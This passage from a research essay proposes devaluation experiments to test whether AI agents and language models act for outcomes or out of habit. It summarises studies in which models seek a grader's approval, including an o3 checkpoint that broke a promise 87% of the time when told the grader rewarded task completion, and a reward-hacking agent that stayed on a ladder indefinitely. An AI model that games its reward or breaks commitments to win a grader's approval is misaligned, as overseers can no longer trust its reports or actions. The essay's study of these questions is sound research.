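A selective drop of 0.44 does not rule out direct overwrite. If each door's corridor resembles the room it leads to, the formula can give a large number even if the agent doesn't know where the doors lead.

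To test whether the outcome was the reason, the experimenter returns to the network as it was before the first phase and trains a second set of copies with the destinations swapped, so that door A leads to Y and door B leads to X. The doors and corridors still look the same. Both sets then get the same devaluation data for X. If the agent avoids a door because it leads to X, the original copies will avoid A and the swapped copies will avoid B. If it avoids A because A resembles X, both sets will avoid A.

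Both effects can occur together. As a first approximation, let L be the part of the drop that follows the link and R the part that follows the resemblance. Then

original copies: B − A = L + R

swapped copies: A − B = L − R

so L is half the sum of the two differences and R is half the gap between them. In another invented example, the original copies take A at 0.25 and B at 0.72, a difference of 0.47. The swapped copies take A at 0.55 and B at 0.42, a difference of 0.13. L is therefore 0.30 and R is 0.17. An experimenter with only the original copies would have attributed all 0.47 to the outcome.

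Before devaluation, both sets of copies need to have learned their links equally well and to use the doors equally often. Otherwise, the comparison will mix up the quality of learning with the effect of the link. The words for the choices can also bias the results, so Schulz repeated every test with the two answer tokens exchanged, and a devaluation experiment should do the same.

Experimenters can't easily exchange outcomes that a language model already knew from its original training, so this control is unavailable for the actions that lead to them. This is unfortunate because models seem to combine a new fact with old knowledge more easily than they combine two new facts.

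### Teaching a link after the devaluation

If the drop moves to B in the swapped copies, it depends on what the agent learned in the first phase. However, the agent may still not be using any knowledge of where the door leads. The left door and X appear together in thousands of episodes, and that alone may lead the network to process them with many of the same weights. Training at X would then make A rarer too. In the swapped copies, the right door has appeared with X, so the drop would move to B, just as it would if the outcome were the reason.

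Training one behaviour can change another because earlier training associated the two. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes experiments with two rounds of fine-tuning on pairs of behaviours, such as naming the owl as a favourite animal and the acacia as a favourite tree. The second round targeted only the first behaviour in each pair. The models never named the acacia after either round alone, but the untargeted behaviours appeared at rates of 25% to 93% after both rounds. Acacias are not an outcome of preferring owls, so the change didn't require any knowledge of consequences.

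A stricter test uses links the agent learns only after the devaluation. Suppose the agent also used a green door (action C) and a blue door (action D) in the first phase, and both led to a third room. After the second phase, the experimenter teaches every copy that the green door now leads to X and the blue door to Y. This training must be identical for all copies and must not show the value of either outcome. For a language model, it could use documents about the building's new layout.

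When X lost its value, the agent had no reason to associate it with the green door. The experimenter can confirm this by testing C and D before teaching the new links. Suppose the copy with X devalued takes C at 0.80 and D at 0.79 before it learns the links, and C at 0.45 and D at 0.77 afterwards (again, invented numbers). It has then combined the new link with X's lower value. The copy with Y devalued should take D less often after learning the links, and C about as often as before.

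An agent could pass this test without planning, because a successor representation that has learned the green door's new destination would also give the right answer. Carvalho and colleagues point out that the classic devaluation studies had the same limitation, because they in effect changed only rewards. The experimenter could make the test harder by changing the route further along, so that the agent learns only that the hallway behind the green door now leads to X. A successor representation would not reflect this change, just as it did not reflect the barrier in the maze.

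Failing this test is much weaker evidence than passing it. Language models often can't combine two facts from separate documents unless they write out their reasoning, so a model may have learned both the new link and X's value and still go through the green door. Stating the link in the prompt makes the test easier, and the model must still get X's value from its weights.

The extra training may also undo the devaluation, so the experimenter must test the copies at X again. One copy may also learn the links faster than another. To guard against such problems, before training the copies on a new task, Schulz cleared the prompt, reset the optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights, which keeps a record of recent updates) and standardised the scale of certain weights. Standardising the scale matters because two networks can give identical answers yet learn at different speeds.

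### The closest experiments so far

As of late 2026, no published study seems to have run the full experiment on a language model. Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment with a language-model agent to compare two accounts of compulsive behaviour, but nobody has run it.

The closest experiment changes the link between action and outcome without changing the outcome's value. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models act to win the approval of their grader, the automated process that scores their work. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on documents claiming that the grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer another, and a second copy on documents claiming the opposite. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences. In devaluation terms, the grader's approval is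 the outcome, writing in a certain style is the action, and the documents teach a new link between them. Reinforcement learning may already have made the outcome valuable.

The researchers also used documents about honesty, on two checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In the test, the model had to promise not to use a certain tool but needed that tool to finish its task. The later checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. The earlier checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A link taught late can therefore substantially change a language model's actions, at least when the model can reason in writing.

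Several details of this study would carry over to devaluation:

- In early trials, the documents described only one party's wishes, and the models assumed that other parties wanted the same. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read about an invented European law on coding style and concluded that the leadership supported it. A model that reads that X is worthless might similarly conclude that Y is worthless too. Højmark and colleagues solved the problem by including opposite preferences in every set of documents. The devaluation documents could state that X has lost its value and Y has kept it, or the reverse.
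- Both sets of honesty documents made the earlier checkpoint break fewer promises than it had before, probably because they kept mentioning honesty. The difference between the two copies was more informative than either copy's change from the original.
- The researchers first tried the method on models that they had trained to please a particular party. It mostly identified the right one, although a model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four test settings. A devaluation experiment needs a similar trial run with one agent built to choose by outcomes and one built to act by reflex.

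They also measured differences in log-odds, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], because rates near 0 or 1 have little room to move. A fall from 0.98 to 0.90 and a fall from 0.60 to 0.52 are both 8 percentage points, but the first is about 1.7 in log-odds and the second about 0.3. If A and B start at different rates, the experimenter should calculate the selective drop in both percentage points and log-odds.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) describes a related experiment in which researchers attached value to one of two zones by steering the internal activity of OLMo-2-32B while it "visited" that zone. The steering affected the model's later choices even when the researchers kept all the text the same. It also affected the model's predictions about a person who had been to neither zone, so the model seems to have treated the value as a property of the place. This shows that value can influence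 choice without appearing in the text. But the value came from steering rather than training, and the model did not have to recall a link between a separate action and the zone.

### Checking each copy

Before testing which door each copy chooses, the experimenter should place it at X and let it choose between X and something of moderate value. If a copy still takes X eagerly, it doesn't find X worthless, so that can't be why it avoids the left door. Jose and Stastny's results showed that asking the model for its opinion of X is not enough.

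The experimenter must also ask every copy where each door leads. A model that answers wrongly may still have the knowledge. After training on documents about both parties, Højmark and colleagues' leadership-trained model answered questions about the European law's preference correctly only 27% of the time. When they trained it on only the documents about the law, it answered almost perfectly. The model seems to have favoured its preferred authority when answering. Similarly, a model that has learned to dislike X may avoid naming it. Asking both where the left door leads and which door leads to X would help to reveal this.

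Checks of unrelated skills need to distinguish ability from willingness. When Wu and colleagues removed the option of answering "I don't know", their "incapable" models got about as many questions right as the "capable" ones. Similarly, the experimenter can instruct each copy to go through the left door. A copy that does so easily hasn't forgotten how. The experimenter should also include an unrelated action, such as opening a window, and a general test of ability. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy on factual questions differed by at most 2.5 points between negative and positive beliefs in two models, but was 1.5 to 5.5 points lower for negative beliefs in Qwen3-8B. The same training can therefore damage some models more than others. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they did not broadly compare their models' responses to unrelated prompts before and after fine-tuning.

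Testing after several lengths of training helps to separate devaluation from forgetting, since Luo and colleagues found that fine-tuning suppresses behaviour well before it erodes knowledge. If the outcome caused the drop, it should appear at about the time the agent starts to avoid X, while the agent still knows the links. A drop that appears only after long training, as other skills decline, looks more like damage. The timing is only suggestive, because an agent that updates its values by replay may show the devaluation effect after some delay.

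Finally, the experimenter must repeat the whole procedure with different random seeds, which change the order of the data and other chance features of training. Running 10,000 test trials on one frozen copy measures that copy precisely but doesn't show whether another copy would turn out the same way. Schulz therefore treated each pair of copies as a single observation. In Schulz's test, the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is 2/2ⁿ, which occurs when all *n* observations point in the same direction. Eight pairs give 0.0078, but five would give 0.0625, so an experiment needs at least six complete sets of copies to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

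Variation between runs may be modest. Højmark and colleagues repeated one fine-tuning procedure five times, and the final rates of the trained coding style ranged from 82% to 86%. However, any two runs shared more than 80% of their documents, and runs with no shared documents would probably have varied more.

### A copy that only reads the material

Language models are also trained on many descriptions of people who lose interest in a prize and stop working for it, so a model could reproduce this pattern without having a goal of its own. Schulz and Scheuber call this explanation extrapolation from text. They illustrate it with a study in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events and lower after a relaxation exercise. Three models from other developers predicted both changes from the texts alone, so the scores could not distinguish an anxiety-like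 state from a plausible continuation of the story.

A proposed control for changes that come from training is a told copy. This is the model from before the training, with the training material or an account of it in its prompt throughout the test. If the told copy changes in the same way as the trained model, the result looks no different from what a description alone would produce.

The most useful told copy has been through the first phase and reads the devaluation material instead of training on it. Its weights haven't changed since the first phase, so if it avoids the left door, forgetting and direct overwrite can't be responsible. It must have used something in the material, most likely by combining the news about X with its knowledge of the door. Running it with swapped links would check whether the material simply makes red walls sound unpleasant. How much less often it chooses the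 left door also indicates roughly how large an outcome-mediated drop to expect in the trained copy.

The results of the two copies can also differ:

- If the told copy avoids the left door and the trained copy does not, the model knows the link and can use it, but training did not make X's new value available when the model chose.
- If the trained copy avoids the door and the told copy does not, training may have damaged or overwritten the action. It may also have changed X's value more deeply than reading did, or the told copy may have ignored the material. Schulz and Scheuber therefore require evidence from a separate task that the told copy can use such a description.

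If both copies avoid the door, they may still do so for different reasons. A told copy also can't settle whether the model is pursuing an outcome or acting out a story about someone who is. To address this, Schulz and Scheuber would give a completely untrained copy the whole history in words, including the first phase. If this copy produced the same pattern of choices, text alone would be enough to explain the pattern. The trained model could still have a goal, because a model with a goal would make the same choices.

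Reading a belief in the prompt can affect behaviour as much as training on it, but does not always. Wu and colleagues put the beliefs they were studying in the prompt, sometimes with a few of the training examples, and reproduced the effects on behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. The exceptions were the two tasks about competence in Qwen3-8B, where only fine-tuning worked. Højmark and colleagues also stated the grader's preferences in the prompt. The models often ignored the statement unless told to think about it, and some treated it as a test. The trained copies followed the grader more at the later o3 checkpoint than at the earlier one, but the prompted models did not. Sutradhar and Roger found that beliefs from a prompt hold up less well under challenge, so the test should not include any pushback.

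Extrapolation is the first of nine alternative explanations in Schulz and Scheuber's table. Five of the others apply directly to devaluation:

- The training may have strengthened a character that the model learned from text, such as a pessimist. The experimenter can tell an untrained copy to play that character and see whether the same drop appears.
- The drop may depend on surface features that the test shares with the training data. It should then disappear when the format and wording change.
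- The model may favour the first option, or refuse to answer. Balancing the order of the options and reporting refusals separately deals with this.
- The training may have damaged the network in general, which the checks of unrelated skills should reveal.
- The drop may be a side effect of the training procedure, including forgetting. Sham training is the control for this.

The remaining three concern measurement. Psychological tests may not work on machines, automatic scorers can be biased, and the model may have memorised published test questions. A devaluation experiment can largely avoid these problems by using invented outcomes and recording choices directly.

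Schulz and Scheuber also audited 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or produced a comparable state in them. Most compared the machine with an identical copy, but no study of a machine trained on text ran a test that ruled out extrapolation. In thirteen studies, the study's own data supported some alternative explanation. In twelve of those, a description, an instruction or a change in the content of the input reproduced at least part of the effect. Two language models coded the studies and agreed on the overall classification of 41, but no human checked the coding. The audit shows how rarely researchers have run the comparison that a devaluation experiment on a language model would need, although it wasn't about devaluation itself.

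### Which control addresses which explanation

| Control | Result if the agent acts for the outcome | Explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devalue X in one copy and Y in another | In each copy, the action leading to the devalued outcome falls further | General forgetting, general caution, a fixed preference for one door | A door may resemble its outcome |
| Sham training | A and B stay about level | Effects of further training on X or Y, whatever their value | Side effects specific to learning that something is bad |
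| Swapped links | The drop moves from A to B | Direct overwrite caused by A's resemblance to X | Associations from the first phase |
| Link taught after devaluation | C falls only after the agent learns where it leads | Associations from the first phase | Whether the agent plans or uses stored predictions |
| Choice at X itself | The agent avoids X | Failed devaluation | Why the agent avoids the door |
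| Questions about the links | All copies answer correctly | Loss of the action-outcome link | Whether the agent uses the link when it chooses |
| Instructed actions and unrelated skills | Performance matches the sham copy | Damage, refusal, loss of the ability to act | Damage too narrow for these tests to detect |
| Several training lengths | The drop appears along with avoidance of X | Slow forgetting, a temporary effect | Delays caused by replay |
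| Several seeds | The drop appears in nearly every set of copies | Chance differences between runs | Biases common to every run |
| Told copy | The told copy also avoids the door | Damage or overwrite, as causes of the told copy's own drop | Whether the trained copy chooses in the same way, and whether either has a goal of its own |

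## If the action persists, has it become an end in itself?

If an agent keeps going through the left door after X has lost its value, it may have come to value the door, or the corridor behind it, for its own sake. At least four other explanations predict the same behaviour.

| Why the agent still goes left | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| The devaluation did not take | Placed at X, the agent still collects the reward eagerly |
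| It has lost the action-outcome link | It avoids X, but cannot say where the left door leads |
| It has not combined the two facts | It knows both, and avoids the door once it reasons in writing or the prompt states the link |
| A is a habit | It goes left only when it meets the old cues |
| It values the door or the corridor for itself | It takes new, untrained actions to get there, even when X is no longer at the end |

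These causes can occur together. A lost link explains why the agent fails to stop going left, but something must still make it go left, possibly a habit. The experimenter should check the causes roughly in the order of the table, starting with whether the agent still wants X.

### Devaluation that is too weak

In *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026), Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues warn that an incomplete devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits. For example, suppose two doors are open, where A is worth 0.9 times the reward at X and B is worth 0.54. If training cuts the reward at X from 1 to 0.7, A is still worth 0.63, so an agent that plans perfectly will keep choosing A. It should switch to B only when the reward at X falls below 0.6.

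Strong enough devaluation may also disrupt habits. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, reviewed experiments in which a cue associated with an outcome prompts the action that used to produce it. Weak or partial devaluation, such as letting people eat their fill of a food, left this effect intact, while complete devaluation substantially disrupted it. An experimenter should therefore devalue X by several amounts in separate copies of the network, because a single mild devaluation could make almost any agent look insensitive to the outcome's value.

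### Long practice in people

The usual explanation for persistence is that practice has turned the action into a habit. De Wit and colleagues tried to create habits this way in the five experiments of *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, but more practice did not make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of them.

In the first experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists. They practised with each signal either 2 or 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, which removed the reason to press that pedal. Responses to its signal fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the other signal, and the amount of practice made no reliable difference. A second experiment used loud noises and up to 96 practice trials per signal. People with 48 trials seemed slightly less sensitive to devaluation than people with 4, but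 people with 96 did not.

The last two experiments tried to replicate the only published study that had produced habits in people through long practice. In one of them, people pressed keys for M&Ms and popcorn. One group made about 2,100 responses in a day, and the other made about 11,400 over three days. They then ate as much as they wanted of one of the two foods. Afterward, both groups pressed less for that food, by similar amounts.

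In all five experiments, people still responded to some extent for outcomes that had lost their value. The amount of practice did not explain this, so persistence alone is poor evidence that practice has built a habit. De Wit and colleagues point out that the test measures only the balance between habit and goal-directed control, so someone who keeps responding may have a strong habit or weak goal-directed control.

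The failures do not show that people can't form habits in a laboratory. Even three days of training may be too short, and de Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which new habits took 66 days to form on average. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) did find signs of rigid responding after a week of training. People made more mistaken responses for outcomes that had lost their value than for outcomes that had never had any. But *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports three more failures, using a test that changed how responding affected the chance of a reward.

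### Habits without a stored value

The Q-learning agent in the earlier example goes left because its stored value for A is out of date. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed a different kind of habit in 2019, one that involves no value at all. In their model, as Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) describe in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, a habit grows stronger simply because the agent repeats the action. A simple rule of this kind, applied each time the agent takes the action in a given situation, is

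h ← h + α(1 − h)

where h is the strength of the habit and α is the learning rate. With α at 0.1, a habit that starts at 0 reaches 0.65 after 10 repetitions and 0.96 after 30. No reward appears in the rule, so making X worthless has no effect on h.

An experimenter could tell the two kinds of habit apart by letting the agent learn again after the main test. As in the earlier example, a single trip to the worthless X lowers the Q-learner's value for A. The same trip slightly strengthens a value-free habit, although another process in the agent may still override that habit.

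Nebe and colleagues tested this idea in people with two new tasks. In one, how often people chose an option varied independently of its reward, and the other had no external rewards. Choosing an option more often during training led to more habitual behaviour later. This kind of habit was largely unrelated to the older, value-based measures. We should be careful about treating an agent with stored values as the standard model of a habit, even though its behaviour in a devaluation test looks habitual.

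Networks that learn by imitation could easily acquire value-free habits, because their training makes the demonstrated action more likely regardless of the outcome's value.

### Brief training, long training and silencing

Schulz and Scheuber propose an experiment to find out why a machine keeps responding for a devalued outcome. They are interested in compulsive behaviour, for which psychiatry has two competing accounts. On one account, goal-directed control is too weak because the agent's record of which response earns which outcome is poor. On the other, habit is too strong because a pathway in the network leads straight from the cue to the response.

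The experimenter trains one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy for much longer, rewarding responses to cues. The experimenter then devalues the outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it has lost its value, and tests both copies without feedback. The experimenter also asks each copy which response earns which outcome, and finally switches off the part of the network that links cues to responses.

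| Test | If goal-directed control is too weak | If habit is too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Brief against long training | The agent ignores devaluation about equally after both | It ignores devaluation only after long training |
| Knowledge of outcomes | Poor | Intact |
| Silencing the cue-to-response pathway | It still ignores devaluation | It becomes sensitive to devaluation |

The conclusion depends mainly on silencing. A language model might produce the pattern in the first two rows by extrapolating from text about habits. To check for this, Schulz and Scheuber would run a told copy and ask other language models to predict the results in advance. Silencing changes the network while its input stays the same, so the input can't explain a change in the response.

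The two accounts leave out an agent that values the action itself. Such an agent would presumably know where each response leads and keep responding after silencing, and neither account predicts that combination. An agent that knows the facts but cannot combine them could show the same pattern, so the experimenter would have to test for that inability separately.

Silencing could also make an agent stop responding altogether, which might look like restored sensitivity. If sensitivity has been restored in the two-door experiment, the silenced agent should avoid the left door and still go through the right one.

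An experimenter can't run the silencing test without being able to tell the network's habit pathway from its goal-directed one. Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that this is usually the case, because current networks mix many functions in the same components. That leaves only the first two rows, and a match there counts only if the other language models did not predict it. Agents like Dreamer may be easier to study, since their policy network and world model are separate. An experimenter could bypass the policy network and choose actions by planning in the world model. If the agent then avoided the left door, the policy network would be the likely source of the persistence.

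### Related behaviour in language-model agents

Two studies from 2026 found language-model agents pursuing something useless or repeating an action that no longer fitted their task. Neither study retrained an outcome's value, so neither is a devaluation experiment.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square in small mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of 100 runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key lying on one of them in 67% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than in identical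 mazes without a key, 71% against 76%.

The model may not value keys for themselves. Many wrong moves would head towards the key by chance, so the 75% is less striking than it looks. The prompt explained what the key and door symbols meant, which may have suggested that the key mattered. The model may also have learned from other games and stories that keys are usually worth collecting. In that case, it still wanted only the goal but was wrong about the key's usefulness. The researchers changed the maze but never trained the model to see the key as worthless.

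The other study is closer to the idea of habit. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, fine-tuned seven open models on demonstrations of household chores, science experiments and online shopping. At various points in training, they tested the models on a moment from a recorded episode, changing only the task in the prompt so that the recorded next action was wrong. The table shows how often four of the models still took the recorded action in the household tasks.

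| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 20 steps | After 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 3.5% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 2.1% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% | 11.1% | 42.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0% | 14.0% | 55.0% |

The rate rose between the start and end of training in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on the one model trained that way, raising its rate in the shopping tasks from 10% to 35%.

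Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on demonstrations that began by restating the task, but this did not solve the problem. In one case, the trained model correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. An agent's correct answer about its task, or about where a door leads, therefore doesn't show that the answer controls its next action.

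We would expect the increase with training if the models were forming habits triggered by the situation. The models also attended less to the task description as training went on. But the researchers changed only which outcome the prompt asked for, not the outcomes' learned values. A model could fail their test because it had become worse at using instructions, yet still respond correctly when training made an outcome worthless.

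Adding a penalty to the training objective partly reversed the effect. The penalty applied when a recorded response became too predictable under a similar but different task, compared with how predictable it had been before fine-tuning. With the penalty, Qwen3-8B repeated unsuitable actions less often, and its average success on new kinds of task rose from 42.5% to 47.6%. How easily an agent forms habits therefore seems to depend partly on the training objective, as well as on the amount of training.

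### Offering a new route

A habit depends on the cues present when the agent learned it. But an agent that values a place or object for its own sake should also be willing to reach it in ways it has never practised.

Suppose the experimenter suspects that the agent has come to value the corridor behind the left door. The experimenter seals the far ends of both corridors, so that neither leads to X or Y, and makes sure the agent knows this. The agent then starts in an unfamiliar room with two levers it has never pulled. The experimenter explains in the prompt that one lever takes it to the left corridor and the other to the right.

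An agent that values the left corridor should pull that corridor's lever more often than the other one. If the agent only has a habit of going through the left door, it will still do so whenever it sees the door, but it should show no preference between the levers. In an invented example, both agents go through the left door in 85 of 100 trials, but the first agent picks the left corridor's lever in 80 and the second agent picks it in 50.

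The levers must not resemble the doors in appearance or wording, or the old habit could carry over. The experimenter also needs to know that the agent can use a new lever. If it won't pull an unfamiliar lever to reach Y, which it still values, its indifference between the corridors means little.

The agent may instead value going through the door, whatever is behind it. To test this, the experimenter can hide the left door and add a new switch that reveals it. Wanting to go through the door would give the agent a reason to press the switch, but a habit triggered by seeing the door would not.

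An outdated stored value can look like intrinsic value in these tests. Suppose a Q-learning agent still values the left corridor at 0.9 because X was worth 1 when the agent last walked there. If it learns about the levers by trying them, the lever for that corridor will acquire a value of up to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The agent will then choose a new route to the corridor, but only because of what used to be at the end. The experimenter can distinguish the two by letting the agent keep learning while it visits the sealed corridor. An outdated estimate should soon fall, but if the agent has an internal reward for being in the corridor, its preference should last.

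*On the origin of the reward function* (2025) describes an experiment by Rescorla in which animals learned that a visual cue came before food, and then that a tone came before the visual cue. When the food stopped being attractive, the animals stopped responding to the visual cue but kept responding to the tone. The tone may have become rewarding in itself, or the animals may simply have learned to respond to it.

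### When a means becomes the goal

A habit is mostly a problem where its old cues appear, but an agent that values a means for its own sake may seek it out and never move on to the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how severe this failure can be with a three-state example. The starting state gives no reward, the intermediate state gives a reward of −1 per step, and the goal beyond it gives a large reward, M. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the starting state, where each attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability, ε. It can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

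An agent that always moves on earns an average reward per step of

ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.19. Suppose the training reward mistakenly gives the agent 1 for each step in the intermediate state, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Under that training reward, staying earns 1 per step and moving on earns only about 0.21, so the agent stays. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible.

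In 2018, researchers trained agents to play Atari games using reward functions learned from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key. Marklund and colleagues report that the learned reward function gave credit for promising positions, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

In both cases the reward function rewarded the means directly, so the examples don't show that an agent trained only on the right goal will come to value the steps towards it. They do give experimenters a reason to check whether the first phase of a devaluation experiment rewarded any of those steps. If that phase included a small reward for going through the left door, to speed up learning, the agent still has a good reason to go through it after X becomes worthless.

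The remedy also depends on the cause. Retraining the agent at the left door could weaken a habit, but an agent that values the corridor might find another way in. Devaluing X further would not stop that agent either, because it no longer goes there for X. The training would have to change how much the agent values the corridor.
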